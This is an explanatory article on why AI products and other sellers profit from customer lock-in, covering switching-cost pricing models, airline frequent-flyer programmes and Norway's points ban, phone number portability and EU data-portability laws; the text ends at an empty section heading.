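# Economic incentives for AI products to reward users for growing dependence

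## Why sellers profit from customers who cannot easily leave

AI products often become more useful the more a person uses them. A chatbot accumulates a record of the user's projects and preferences. A companion app, a chatbot sold mainly as a friend, partner or character, accumulates a shared history. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools and permissions the user has given it, ends up holding the user's logins and daily work routines. All of this makes leaving harder, and a seller can usually earn more from people who would find it hard to leave. A company may therefore profit from rewarding the kind of use that makes leaving harder.

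Economists have studied this incentive since the 1980s in markets such as banking, air travel and telephones. In their models, whether a customer who cannot easily leave ends up poorer depends largely on how hard sellers compete for that customer at the start and what a seller can change once the customer has settled in.

### Switching costs and dependence

A *switching cost* is what a customer loses in money, time, data, status or skill by moving to another supplier. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, writes that it arises when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another, such as completing the paperwork for a bank account or learning a software package. For AI services, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and the personalisation built on it, the set-up that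 connects a model to outside tools, and the prompt libraries and tests that a firm has tuned to one model.

*Lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep a customer from moving to a rival whose offer would otherwise be better. An *escalating benefit* is a reward that grows with accumulated use and that the customer loses, at least in part, by leaving. For example, if a discount rises by one percentage point for every year of unbroken subscription, the amount a customer loses by leaving grows from 1% of the price after one year to 10% after ten.

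*Dependence* is how much worse off a user would be after leaving a product, once every cost of moving has been paid. As a formula:

dependence = value of staying − (value of the best alternative − switching cost)

A user's best alternative to a product may be a rival or doing without. In an invented example, measured in dollars a month after subtracting each product's price, staying is worth 30 to the user and the best rival is worth 34. The trouble of switching, spread over the months ahead, is equivalent to 10. Dependence is 30 − (34 − 10) = 6. The user is also locked in, because they stay even though the rival is better by 4. Dependence is worth money to the seller, who could raise the price by almost 6 before this user left.

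A seller can widen the gap between what staying and leaving are worth to the user in two ways. It can improve the product until staying is worth 36 instead of 30, which doubles dependence to 12 and makes the user 6 better off. Or it can make leaving worth less. If it blocks data export, so that moving costs 16, dependence also rises to 12, but staying is still worth 30 and leaving drops from 24 to 18. Leaving also drops to 18 for a user whose own skill has faded through disuse, because doing without the product is then worth less.

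*Retention*, the share of users still using a product after a given period, does not by itself distinguish between these cases. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) treats as a central question whether people who use only one AI assistant do so because it suits them best or because of lock-in. It measures which tasks people actually send to more than one assistant, separately from whether they have merely tried another.

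Price data do not settle the matter either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* infers switching costs from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there (tokens are the word fragments by which sellers meter text). Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, while open models with about 90% of their performance cost $0.23. The inference is weak because switching between models on OpenRouter is nearly effortless, so willingness to pay for the last 10% of performance explains the figures at least as well as lock-in does. Even for supermarket goods, where researchers have years of purchase records, the answer varies widely. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, found that brand loyalty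 accounts for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of observed choices across the categories they studied.

AI may also remove some switching costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can take over the labour of migration, such as matching data formats and testing connections, so lock-in that consisted only of that labour disappears. On this argument, lock-in would remain where users cannot export context, such as a long history of interactions, or where other people refuse to move too. If so, the switching costs that matter most for AI products are those that build up through use, including those from *within-user learning*, in which a product improves for one person based on that person's past use.

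### Bargains first, high prices later

The standard model of pricing in markets where customers cannot easily leave has two periods. Two sellers compete for a customer who will buy once in each period, and neither seller can commit in the first period to a price for the second. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analyses a version in which the sellers' products differ and switching costs partly lock buyers in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, also discusses the simplest version, with identical products, which is easy to work through by hand.

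In an invented example, each unit costs a seller $10, switching sellers costs the buyer $4, and everyone values a dollar in the later period at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). In the later period, a rival would sell at cost, so switching would cost the buyer $10 + $4 = $14 in total. The current seller can therefore charge just under $14 and keep the sale, for a profit of about $4. In the first period, that future profit is worth about 0.9 × $4 = $3.60.

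In the first period, whoever wins the customer gains 3.6 later on, so the sellers undercut each other until the price falls by that amount, to 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. The buyer's discounted total is 6.4 + 0.9 × 14 = 19, the same as the 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 they would have paid without a switching cost. In general, the first price is the unit cost minus the discounted switching cost, and the later price is the unit cost plus the switching cost, so the switching cost cancels out of the discounted total. Economists call this pattern of a low price followed by a high one "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

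Suppose the seller drops a file format or stops offering a usable export after the sale, raising the cost of moving from 4 to 7. The seller can now raise the later price to 17, because moving to the rival would also cost the buyer 10 + 7 = 17. The buyer has already paid 6.4, expecting the cost of moving to stay at 4, so the total becomes 6.4 + 0.9 × 17 = 21.7, leaving the buyer 2.7 worse off.

| Invented numbers: unit cost 10, discount factor 0.9 | First price | Later price | Buyer's discounted total |
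|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Switching cost of 4 | 6.4 | 14 | 19 |
| Seller raises it from 4 to 7 after the sale, and nobody expected it | 6.4 | 17 | 21.7 |
| Seller raises it from 4 to 7 after the sale, and all sellers expected to do so | 3.7 | 17 | 19 |

In the last row, every seller knows from the beginning that it will be able to raise the switching cost to 7, so competition drives the first price down to 3.7, which fully compensates the buyer. The buyer loses the 2.7 only if the opening price doesn't account for it. In an example of Klemperer's, Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors to keep other manufacturers from selling compatible blades. A software update is the equivalent for a digital product. A seller can also hold its fee at 10 and let quality fall by 4, which takes as much from the buyer as raising the price by 4.

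### What the harmless result depends on

The buyer breaks even only if they anticipate the switching cost, sellers really compete for new customers, and the seller cannot later raise that cost beyond what it compensated the buyer for up front.

When sellers are identical, buyers get a low first price even if they consider only today's prices, because the sellers anticipate the later profit and bid the first price down to 6.4. The buyer's foresight starts to matter when sellers differ. Suppose one seller can raise the switching cost to 7, while the other has committed to keeping it at 4 and offers a first price of 6.4. A buyer who compares only today's prices will accept 6.39 from the first seller and end up paying about 21.7 in total, while a buyer who looked ahead would refuse anything above 3.7 from that seller. Short-sighted buyers therefore give the advantage to the seller with more power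 to make leaving hard.

Buyers can also misjudge their own future behavior. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) models consumers who expect to switch to a better deal soon but keep putting it off. Because they think of the first contract as temporary, they don't look hard for the best opening offer. This weakens the fierce early competition assumed in the two-period model, so buyers get no early bargain to offset the later price. Many free trials and introductory subscriptions plausibly work like this, though the argument is theoretical.

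Competition for new customers usually can't push the first price below zero, and much consumer software is already free. With a unit cost of 2 and the same switching cost of 4, sellers would have to set a first price of 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 to compete away the discounted later profit. They would be paying people to sign up, which would attract many who wanted only the money. If the first price stops at zero, the buyer pays 0 now and 6 later, a discounted total of 5.4, compared with 3.8 without the switching cost. Sellers may still compete for the remaining 1.6 of profit through advertising and promotion, but that doesn't lower the buyer's price. Klemperer notes that competition can use up the later profits in socially wasteful marketing, so buyers lose even where sellers gain nothing. He adds that low-then-high pricing distorts what people buy. When printers are cheap and ink is expensive, for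 example, people buy too good a printer and then print too little.

Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs can either raise or lower average prices, but on balance seem more likely to raise them. One reason they give is that sellers with established customers stop competing hard for each other's customers. Another, from Klemperer's 1987 paper, is that buyers realise a seller with a large market share will charge more later, so they respond less eagerly to its price cuts, which gives sellers less reason to make them.

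### When switching costs lower prices

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) make a serious counter-argument in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, which studies orange juice purchases. They point out that in a two-period model, the seller can charge loyal customers more in the second period because there are no later sales to protect. Real sellers keep selling to the same customers, so they have a motive to *harvest*, by charging loyal customers more, and a motive to *invest*, by cutting prices to win customers who will then be loyal. Earlier long-run models had found that harvesting was the stronger motive, but an influential one assumed that a customer who had bought once would never leave. Dubé and colleagues let customers switch brands despite the cost.

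In their simplest simulation, two identical firms compete over one customer forever. The average price paid is 1.81 with no switching cost and falls to 1.44 when the switching cost is 2. It rises back above 1.81 only when the switching cost reaches about 4, when the customer stays with the same firm 87% of the time. When they made the firms short-sighted, the investing motive disappeared and, in their main version, every increase in the switching cost raised prices.

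*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* examines which part of that curve real markets occupy, using purchase records from a large Midwestern city for 1993 to 1995. The records covered 354 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 444 that bought tub margarine. The researchers estimated switching costs from households that tried a less-preferred brand during a temporary price cut and kept buying it after prices returned to normal. The average switching cost was 19% of the price for orange juice and 13% for margarine. With these values in the simulated market, prices were lower than with no switching costs. For orange juice, in the version that fitted the data best, prices rose above that baseline only when the researchers tripled the estimates. In the published version of the paper, from 2009, the simulated reduction is as large as 18%.

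Luís Cabral, an economist at New York University, explained in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* why a small switching cost can lower prices when firms are similar. The firm that has the customer can charge slightly more, while its challenger must charge slightly less. If each is about equally likely to make the sale, these changes cancel out on average. But every firm also cuts its price to win customers it can profit from later, so the average price falls. When the switching cost is large, or one firm is much more likely to make the sale because its product is better, the incentive to charge locked-in customers more can outweigh the incentive to cut prices.

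Friction in an AI market is not necessarily bad for users, because a mild amount may make companies compete harder for them. But the orange juice finding concerns switching costs of a fixed size. An orange juice brand cannot make rival juices harder for its customers to use, whereas a company that holds a customer's files and history can do something close to that. The orange juice data do not show what happens when a company raises switching costs in this way.

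### Habit

Using a product can also change how much a person wants it later. Economists' standard model of this comes from *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988). In the model, past consumption of a good builds up a stock, called consumption capital, that wears off with time. A person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later, a definition that covers jogging and religion as well as cigarettes. An addiction is beneficial if the stock raises the person's later well-being and earnings, and harmful if it lowers them. Harmful addictions also bring tolerance, so the same amount satisfies less than it used to. In the earlier example, the value of staying might drop from 30 to 27 while the value of leaving drops from 24 to 15. Dependence, the gap between the two, would then double from 6 to 12, although the user is worse off either way. Becker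 and Murphy assumed that people foresee all this and plan for it, and the evidence is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found earlier support for the model very fragile, but its own test showed that smokers do react to cigarette tax increases that legislators have announced but not yet put into effect. The assumption looks weaker for digital products. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid people for a limited time to cut their social media use and found that the effect outlasted the payments, which suggests habit. They also found that people were inattentive to the habits they were forming. In a later policy brief on the experiment, which involved about 2,000 American adults, Allcott and colleagues attribute roughly a third of social media use to digital addiction. Users who do not foresee a habit will not ask for a lower initial price in return for forming it.

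### What each revenue model rewards

How much a seller gains when customers use a product, rather than just remain customers, depends on how it charges. This matters more for AI than for most earlier software because every answer takes computing power that somebody has to pay for. The table assumes that each answer costs the seller 1 cent.

| Invented numbers, per user per month | Flat subscription of $20 | Advertising at 1.5 cents an answer | Metered price of 3 cents an answer |
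|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's margin at 200 answers | $18.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Seller's margin at 1,500 answers | $5.00 | $7.50 | $30.00 |
| Seller's margin at 3,000 answers | −$10.00 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| Effect of one more answer | −1 cent | +0.5 cents | +2 cents |

With a flat subscription, the seller profits from renewals. In any one month the most profitable subscribers are those who pay and ask almost nothing, so the seller gains from whatever keeps people paying. A large archive that they would hate to lose may do that without any extra use. More use helps the seller only if it leads to renewal. Suppose a subscription is $20 a month, each answer costs the seller one cent, and someone who asks for 200 answers a month renews 80% of the time. That person stays for five months on average and brings in $90 after the cost of the answers. If 600 answers a month raised the renewal rate to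 95%, the average stay would be 20 months and the total $280. At 1,500 answers a month and a 97% renewal rate, the total would fall to about $167. A seller with these numbers wants customers to form a moderate habit and has good reason to cap the heaviest users.

Each answer gives the seller another place to advertise, so a product that prolongs conversations earns more even if the user already has what they came for. This incentive is limited by the cost of producing each answer, a limit that barely applies to social media. If an answer cost 1 cent to produce and advertisers paid only 0.8 cents for it, the seller would lose 0.2 cents on each one and would want fewer messages with more advertising in each. Switching costs also help the seller, though less visibly, because users who cannot easily leave will put up with more advertisements, which later take up more of their attention.

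Metered sales reward volume, and at these prices they do so more strongly than flat or free plans do. The seller earns money from longer answers and needless extra steps just as it does from useful work. Unlike people on flat or free plans, though, metered buyers get a bill that shows what the volume costs, which acts as a check on the seller.

Providers that charge by usage still have a reason to lock customers in. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how providers cut their costs by caching text they have already processed, so that the model need not process it again. A provider can pass the saving on to customers, keep it as profit or spend it on quality. But the cache stays in that provider's system, so a customer who switches in the middle of a long task loses it. The paper suggests that where switching costs are already moderate or high, caching may be worth more to the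 provider as a way to keep customers than as an immediate price cut. A discount on cached text would then be a small escalating benefit, since the saving grows as the work accumulates and the customer loses it by leaving.

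## Frequent-flyer programmes and Norway's ban on domestic points

American Airlines started its frequent-flyer programme in May 1981, and airlines around the world soon copied it. These programmes are a long-running example of an escalating benefit. Norway is one of the few countries whose competition authority has banned part of such a programme. From 2002 to 2013, travellers could not earn points on SAS flights within Norway.

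### Points and tiers

Most programmes combine points with status. Members exchange points, often called miles, for free flights or upgrades. In early 2002 a domestic trip on Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) earned 1,200 points in business class and 600 in economy, according to *Konkurranseloven § 3-10* (2002), a decision by Norway's competition authority, Konkurransetilsynet. A free trip required 12,000 points, the equivalent of ten trips in business class or twenty in economy. Points expired after five years. Paid bookings took priority, so free trips mostly filled seats that SAS did not expect to sell.

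Status depends on how much a member flies in a year. *Reaching for Gold*, by Orhun, Guo and Hagemann, describes the rules at the three leading traditional US airlines in 2010 and 2011. A member who flew 25,000 miles between January and December reached the first tier, which brought lower baggage fees, priority boarding and better odds of an upgrade for the rest of that year and all of the next. Further tiers began at 50,000 and 75,000 miles. A member who stopped at 24,000 miles got no status and started again from zero in January.

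The benefits therefore rise faster than spending. Someone who flies 50,000 miles on one airline reaches its second tier, while someone who splits the same miles evenly between two airlines reaches only the first tier at each. Points alone give frequent flyers less reason to stay with one airline, because someone who flies every week will soon earn a free flight anyway, and a trip with a rival delays it only slightly.

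In an invented example, a traveller in December is one flight short of a status tier with her usual airline and has one trip left to make that year. She expects to take 12 flights with the airline next year, and status would be worth $10 on each. That makes $120, or $108 today if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Her usual airline charges $200 for the trip, and a rival offers an equally good flight for $150. She turns the rival down because she would save $50 but lose status worth $108. The rival would win her only by charging less than $92, which is 54% below her usual airline's fare.

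The discount depends on how much this one booking changes her chance of reaching the tier:

discount needed = value of status × (chance of status if she books her usual airline − chance if she books the rival)

| Invented numbers: status worth $108 | Chance with usual airline | Chance with rival | Discount the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, first trip of the year | 35% | 30% | $5.40 |
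| November, one flight short, 90% sure of another trip | 100% | 90% | $10.80 |
| December, one flight short, last trip | 100% | 0% | $108 |
| December, five flights short, last trip | 0% | 0% | $0 |

In Orhun and colleagues' model, a member's switching cost rises as she approaches the pace needed to reach the tier, and can fall again if she is far ahead of it. A rival airline might easily win over a traveller in January but find it almost impossible to do so in December.

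### How people respond to a nearby reward

In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) found that customers with a café loyalty card bought coffee more often as they approached a free cup. They also compared a ten-stamp card with a twelve-stamp card that came with two stamps already on it. Both cards required ten purchases, but customers with the twelve-stamp card finished in a median of 10 days, against 15 for the others, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. The researchers argue that effort depends on the proportion of stamps still needed, so a card that starts one-sixth full feels closer to completion. Their tests ruled out habit and worry about expiry as causes of the faster buying. However, buying coffee sooner does not show that customers would turn down a better café.

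*Do Frequency Reward Programs Create Switching Costs?* (Hartmann and Viard, 2007) tested whether accumulated credits lock customers in, using a year of purchases at a southern California golf course that gave players a free round for every ten they played. The most frequent players earned over 80% of the rewards and made more than two-thirds of all purchases, but their incentive to play barely changed as they collected credits, so the programme did little to lock them in. Occasional players could face a substantial switching cost when close to a free round, but they rarely got that close.

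The evidence of lock-in is stronger for status tiers, which have a deadline and a bigger prize. Orhun and colleagues analysed the bookings of about 3.5 million members of a leading US airline's programme in 2010 and 2011. Members who were close to the pace needed for the first tier paid about 8% more, on average, relative to others on the same flight. They also became more likely to book the airline on routes where its competitors had more appeal. Both effects weakened when members were well behind or well ahead of the pace, and reset when a new year's count began. Habit would not produce that pattern, because it should carry over into the new year. The researchers had no data on members' trips with other airlines, so they had to assume that members' travel needs and flight preferences did not change with progress towards the tier.

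In Denmark in 2009, members of SAS's EuroBonus programme needed 60,000 points to reach the Gold tier. Usually, fewer members reach each higher points total, but more Danish members had between 60,000 and 60,999 points than between 59,000 and 59,999, as Norway's competition authority reports in *The Reintroduction of Frequent Flyer Programs (FFPs) in Norway* (OECD, 2016). Some had evidently taken an extra trip or bought a more expensive ticket to reach Gold. The economists Frode Steen and Lars Sørgard found the same effect across several markets, though it involved few members. They argued that it understates lock-in because members far from a threshold may also favour SAS, but they supported this with a numerical example rather than data.

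Travellers may also stay loyal to an airline for reasons other than its rewards. In *Airline choice, switching costs and frequent flyer programmes*, Carlsson and Löfgren (2006) estimated switching costs on domestic Swedish routes between 1992 and 2002. The costs were substantial. Differences in perceived quality accounted for a large part of them, and frequent-flyer programmes for a smaller but not negligible part.

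### When the employer buys the ticket

Points usually belong to the person who flies, even when an employer pays. If the traveller in the December example had an employer who paid half the fare, she would gain only 50 cents from each dollar the rival took off. The rival would then need to offer a discount of $216, which is more than the whole $200 fare. If the employer paid everything, no discount would persuade her to switch, though company rules might require her to take the cheaper flight.

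*Moral Hazard and Customer Loyalty Programs*, by Basso, Clements and Ross (2009), treats points as a "bribe" that airlines pay employees to book more expensive flights with their employers' money. In their model, an airline gains from a programme if no other airline offers one. When airlines compete through their programmes, fares can rise while profits fall, because the airlines spend the extra revenue on rewards. In the two-period pricing model, a low first price compensates the customer for the later high one, but with frequent-flyer points the compensation can go to the employee while the employer pays the higher fare.

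Orhun and colleagues found evidence for this. They counted a round trip as business travel if it did not include a Saturday night, a rough proxy that is consistent with other signs, such as later booking. As a member approached the tier, the price that member was willing to pay rose more for business trips than for leisure trips. More than a third of the overall increase came from bookings where the traveller was probably not paying. They estimate that companies would save at least 7% of their travel costs if travellers had to pay for their own tickets.

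SAS's rules required members to get their employer's consent before spending points earned on work trips on private travel. SAS admitted that it did not enforce this requirement, and its subsidiary Widerøe told the authority that members used free trips mainly for private travel.

### Why Norway banned domestic points

Norway opened its domestic air market to competition in 1994. The first low-cost challenger, Color Air, began flying in 1998 and cut fares sharply, but could not win business travellers. The OECD's *Airline Competition* (2014), a note by Norway, names the lack of a programme to match SAS's EuroBonus as an important reason. Color Air went bankrupt after thirteen months. By 2001 Braathens, SAS's main domestic rival, was close to bankruptcy too, and the competition authority let SAS buy it. The combined group, which included Widerøe, then had about 98% of the domestic market.

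In March 2002 the authority banned the three airlines from awarding points on domestic flights for five years. Members could still earn points on international flights and spend their existing points on any route. SAS complained to the government, which upheld the decision, and SAS stopped awarding domestic points in July.

The authority argued mainly that the size of SAS's network gave its programme an advantage. A person flying from Oslo to Bergen had reason to consider every other place SAS flew, because trips on all those routes counted towards the same rewards. A newcomer with one route could offer more points per trip, but this would raise its costs per passenger and probably still not be enough. The authority also cited a 1992 study by the transport researcher Steven Nako, in which having a programme was worth about as much to an airline as charging 10% less than a rival without one.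 The advantage grew with the airline's share of departures from the airport.

SAS replied that nearly 60% of business travellers belonged to more than one programme, so none of them was captive. The authority answered that people can hold several cards and still take most of their trips with one airline, using the others only where that airline does not fly. SAS also argued that the expiry of points weakened the programme's hold on people who flew little. The authority accepted this for holidaymakers, but said that a deadline gives frequent business travellers another reason to book everything with one airline. The later American evidence on yearly tiers is consistent with this point about deadlines.

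From October 2001 to February 2009, Sweden barred EuroBonus members from spending points on domestic routes with competition, but let them keep earning points everywhere. The Norwegian authority studied this rule and concluded that earning points, especially towards a tier, was probably the programme's strongest incentive. The Swedish rule had left that incentive in place and was less effective than intended. Norway's ban restricted earning directly, at least for domestic trips.

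### Entry, fares and the end of the ban

Norwegian Air Shuttle, a low-cost airline, started flying four domestic routes in September 2002. By 2011 it flew 23 routes alongside SAS. SAS had told the authority that only a few Norwegian routes had enough passengers for competition, which looks too pessimistic in hindsight. Norwegian Air's share of the domestic market was 12% in 2003 and 36% in 2011, according to Norway's 2014 note. According to its 2016 note, the two airlines had equal shares of passengers by then. Average fares fell over the decade, mainly for economy tickets and on routes with more than one airline.

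When the five years ended in 2007, the government extended the ban to every airline and set no end date. This led to a dispute with the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows the European single-market rules it has agreed to. In 2009 the authority asked whether the ban made it harder for foreign airlines to enter, since they would have to adapt their programmes. Norway answered that adapting would cost them little and that the ban had helped to establish competition.

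After a review in 2011 and 2012, the competition authority proposed lifting the ban only on the busiest routes, which linked Oslo with Bergen, Stavanger and Trondheim. It feared that on quieter routes Norwegian Air would lose business travellers to EuroBonus and have to cut flights. In October 2012 the government decided to keep the whole ban, and the surveillance authority then opened a case against Norway. NewsInEnglish.no reported that SAS brought EuroBonus back in March 2013 through agreements with companies, arguing that the ban did not cover such agreements. Two months later the government lifted the ban entirely. It said competition had become strong enough that a general ban was disproportionate, but it still rejected the surveillance authority's view that the ban was illegal.

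It is hard to say how much of the new competition came from the ban. Norwegian Air called the ban decisive for its decision to enter, and Color Air's failure makes that plausible, but Norwegian Air benefited from the ban and had an interest in defending it. It entered so soon after the ban began that the authority could not separate the effects of the two on fares or passenger numbers. Parliament had also voted to abolish a tax on air passengers from April 2002, and demand was recovering from the attacks of September 2001. SAS's marketing director said that revenue was down 28% in September 2002, according to InsideFlyer's *SAS Struggles in Wake of Government Ban on Miles*, but Norwegian Air started flying that same month. The fall in fares on contested routes is decent evidence that entry made flying cheaper, but it does not show how many of those routes Norwegian Air would have entered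 without the ban.

The return of points in 2013 was a cleaner test, because both airlines were already flying. The authority collected monthly data on 13 routes from January 2011. In its preliminary results, it found no economically significant change in either airline's passengers, capacity or share of seats filled that it could attribute to the programmes. Fares changed somewhat. The share of passengers with flexible tickets, which cost more and earn more points, rose, but the airlines had also changed their ticket categories. The authority concluded that the programmes had had little effect on competition in the short run, but warned that it could have missed slower effects.

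This result does not show whether the ban was needed in 2002, because a rewards programme that does little damage to an established rival can still keep a small entrant out. Norwegian Air was a newcomer on four routes in 2002, but by 2013 it had a nationwide network and its own rewards programme.

### The US inquiry into airline rewards

In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into the frequent-flyer programmes of American, Delta, Southwest and United. It ordered the airlines to provide records and reports on how they devalue points already earned, how they price rewards, what fees they add, and how their programmes affect competition. PYMNTS's *DOT Launches Inquiry Into Rewards Programs of 4 Airlines* reports that the airlines' trade group called the programmes transparent and a way to say "thank you" to returning customers. The department does not appear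 to have published any findings since.

The inquiry focuses on devaluation, in which an airline reduces the value of miles customers have already earned. If the airline raises the number of miles needed for a free flight from 25,000 to 35,000, a member with 100,000 miles can take two free flights instead of four, with 30,000 miles left over. The member chose earlier flights partly to earn those miles and cannot undo that choice. A ban on earning points, like Norway's, would stop future balances from building up but would not protect existing ones. Advance notice of changes, or a guaranteed minimum value for points, would address devaluation more directly.

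In a more recent federal inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is examining whether airlines use customers' personal data to set fares, according to *Are airlines really using 'personalized' pricing for flights?* (Cudahy, 2026).

### Are rewards just price cuts?

Airlines often defend their programmes as discounts for loyal customers. SAS and Braathens made this argument in Norway, saying that each ticket came with a share of a free trip. The golf-course data support the argument for simple reward cards. A free round after ten paid ones takes about 9% off the price for a regular player, and Hartmann and Viard found that regular players hardly changed their behaviour to get it. Norwegian Air's programme also came close to a discount. Each point was worth one krone, members could spend points at once on anything from a flight to a checked bag, and the programme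 had no tiers.

A company that only wants to offer a discount would usually do better to lower its price. In *Profitability of Frequency Reward Programs*, Li and Viard (2026) show that a monopolist earns more from a single price than from a buy-one-get-one-free programme, whatever the mix of customers, but that a programme can earn more than a single price if credits expire. This is a theoretical result about simple reward cards, but it suggests that the airlines' gain may come from deadlines, tiers and employer-paid tickets, where a programme differs most from a discount.

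Evidence on fares also counts against the defence, though not conclusively. The economist Mara Lederman found that when an airline's alliance added members, letting travellers earn and spend points on more routes, demand and fares rose at airports where the airline was dominant. Fares rose most for business travel. *Price Effects and Switching Costs of Airlines Frequent Flyer Program*, a study of Chile by Agostini, Inostroza and Willington, attributes a fare premium of around 18% to the dominant airline's programme. In some theoretical models, however, programmes can make competition more intense, because airlines try harder to sign up customers they can later lock in.

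Higher fares do not necessarily leave travellers worse off, since part of the increase may pay for rewards they value. A self-employed consultant who pays $20 more for a flight and gets $30 worth of benefits is $10 better off. If an employer buys the same ticket, the employee gets the $30 in benefits and the employer pays the extra $20.

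## Number portability and the European data-transfer rights

A phone number ties customers to a company more simply than a frequent-flyer programme, which combines points, tiers and a large route network. Customers who changed phone company used to lose their number, so they had to tell everyone who knew it and replace every business card and advertisement that carried it. Number portability, the right to keep the number, removed that switching cost and left most others in place. Regulators introduced it on known dates, so economists could compare prices before and after.

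### How a number moves

In the United States, toll-free 800 numbers were the first to become portable. From 1986, local phone companies used the three digits after the 800 to determine which long-distance company should receive the call, so a business could not change long-distance company without changing its number. On 1 May 1993 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, made the local companies adopt a system that could direct any 800 number to any long-distance company.

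Mobile numbers move in a similar way, with most of the work falling to the company that wants the customer. According to the FCC, the customer gives the number to the new company, which starts the transfer. The old company cannot refuse, even if the customer owes it money, and a simple transfer must be completed within one business day. *Mobile Number Portability in Hong Kong* describes a similar process, in which customers applied to the new operator, which then contacted the old one.

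### What happened to prices

In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, the economist Brian Viard examined 219 contracts that AT&T wrote or revised for large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free service. The others covered only services that customers could already take to another carrier, so portability gave AT&T no reason to change their prices. Prices fell by 7.8% on the contracts with toll-free service and did not change significantly on the others. A little under half of the fall came between the FCC's decision in August 1991 and the start of portability, which suggests that buyers took into account that they would soon be able to switch.

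Toll-free calls made up only 31% of the average contract. Viard estimates that prices for toll-free service alone fell by about 14%, and a separate comparison of standard rates at AT&T and its main rival, MCI, gave a similar figure. The technology had been available since 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed portability and the lower prices by six years.

This seems to contradict the orange juice simulations, in which modest switching costs lowered prices. The motive to invest in new customers should have been strong in toll-free calling, because the market was growing fast and FCC rules made AT&T charge new and existing customers the same price. Yet prices fell once customers could switch carriers without losing their numbers. The size of the switching cost may explain the difference. Replacing a number printed in thousands of catalogues is much more trouble than buying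 another brand of juice, and large switching costs also raised prices in the simulations.

US mobile customers got number portability in November 2003. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that average monthly prices fell by $0.19 (0.97%) for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.64 (4.84%) for medium plans and $10.29 (6.81%) for the largest. Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, estimated that list prices fell by an average of 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. All major markets got portability at once, so there were no unaffected mobile customers to compare with, and some of the fall might have happened anyway. However, *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (2016), which covers 47 operators in 15 EU countries, also estimates that prices fell, by at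 least 4.15%.

*Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching where transfers were fast, for example under five days, but not where they were slow.

### Why larger companies can gain

Making it easier to leave doesn't necessarily help small companies, because their customers can leave too. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) studied Hong Kong, where number portability began in March 1999. Prices fell, but larger networks were better placed to gain customers. Operators charged less for calls within their own network, so customers of a large network could call more people at the lower rate.

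In a hypothetical example, a call costs 5 cents a minute within a network and 10 cents to another. A customer talks for 300 minutes a month, and her contacts are spread across networks in proportion to their size. She pays $28.50 a month on a network with 10% of the market and $22.50 on one with 50%. Before portability, she might have stayed with the small network because saving $6 a month was not worth losing her number. Once she can keep her number, she has good reason to move to the large network.

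In the United States, larger companies cut their prices more, but which companies gained customers seems to have depended on service quality. Chen and colleagues report that Verizon, which had the best service ratings, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut prices by almost the same percentage. Verizon's average market share then rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2. They conclude that many people had put up with a poor network to keep their number. AT&T's mobile business had other troubles at the time, and in February 2004 it agreed to a takeover by a rival, so portability may not account for the whole loss.

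Similarly, if people could move their chat history freely between AI assistants, many might take it to whichever one is already the best or most popular.

### Three European laws on moving data

*Data portability* is a user's ability to take data from one service and use it in another. Three EU laws provide for it, and they apply to different companies and customers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied to companies of every size since May 2018. Article 20 lets people receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and pass it on to another company. The right covers only data that the company processes automatically, based on the person's consent or a contract with them. The company normally has a month to respond to a request.

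EU privacy regulators explained what "provided" means in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). The word covers what people type into a form and the data their activity generates, such as a list of songs they have played, but not what the company infers. For instance, a household can take its raw smart-meter readings but not a profile a company has created by analysing them. The company must send data directly to another company only where this is technically feasible, and it has no duty to keep its systems compatible with anyone else's. The other company has no duty to accept the data.

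The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. These services belong to very large companies, known as gatekeepers, that many businesses rely on to reach consumers. Article 6(9) gives users of these services, and any company they authorise, free access to the data they have provided or generated there. Access must be continuous and in real time, so users do not have to keep requesting new files. Article 6(10) gives businesses a similar right to data from their own dealings on the service. For example, a shop that sells through Amazon's marketplace can get data about its sales and customers, but it needs customers' consent to get their personal data.

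The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud computing and similar services. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and normally has to complete the move within 30 days. The customer can take the data it put in and the data its use of the service produced, but not the provider's trade secrets. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge a departing customer only what the move costs it, and after that it may charge nothing. It may still charge customers who use two clouds at the same time what it costs to transfer their data.

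### How much people use these rights

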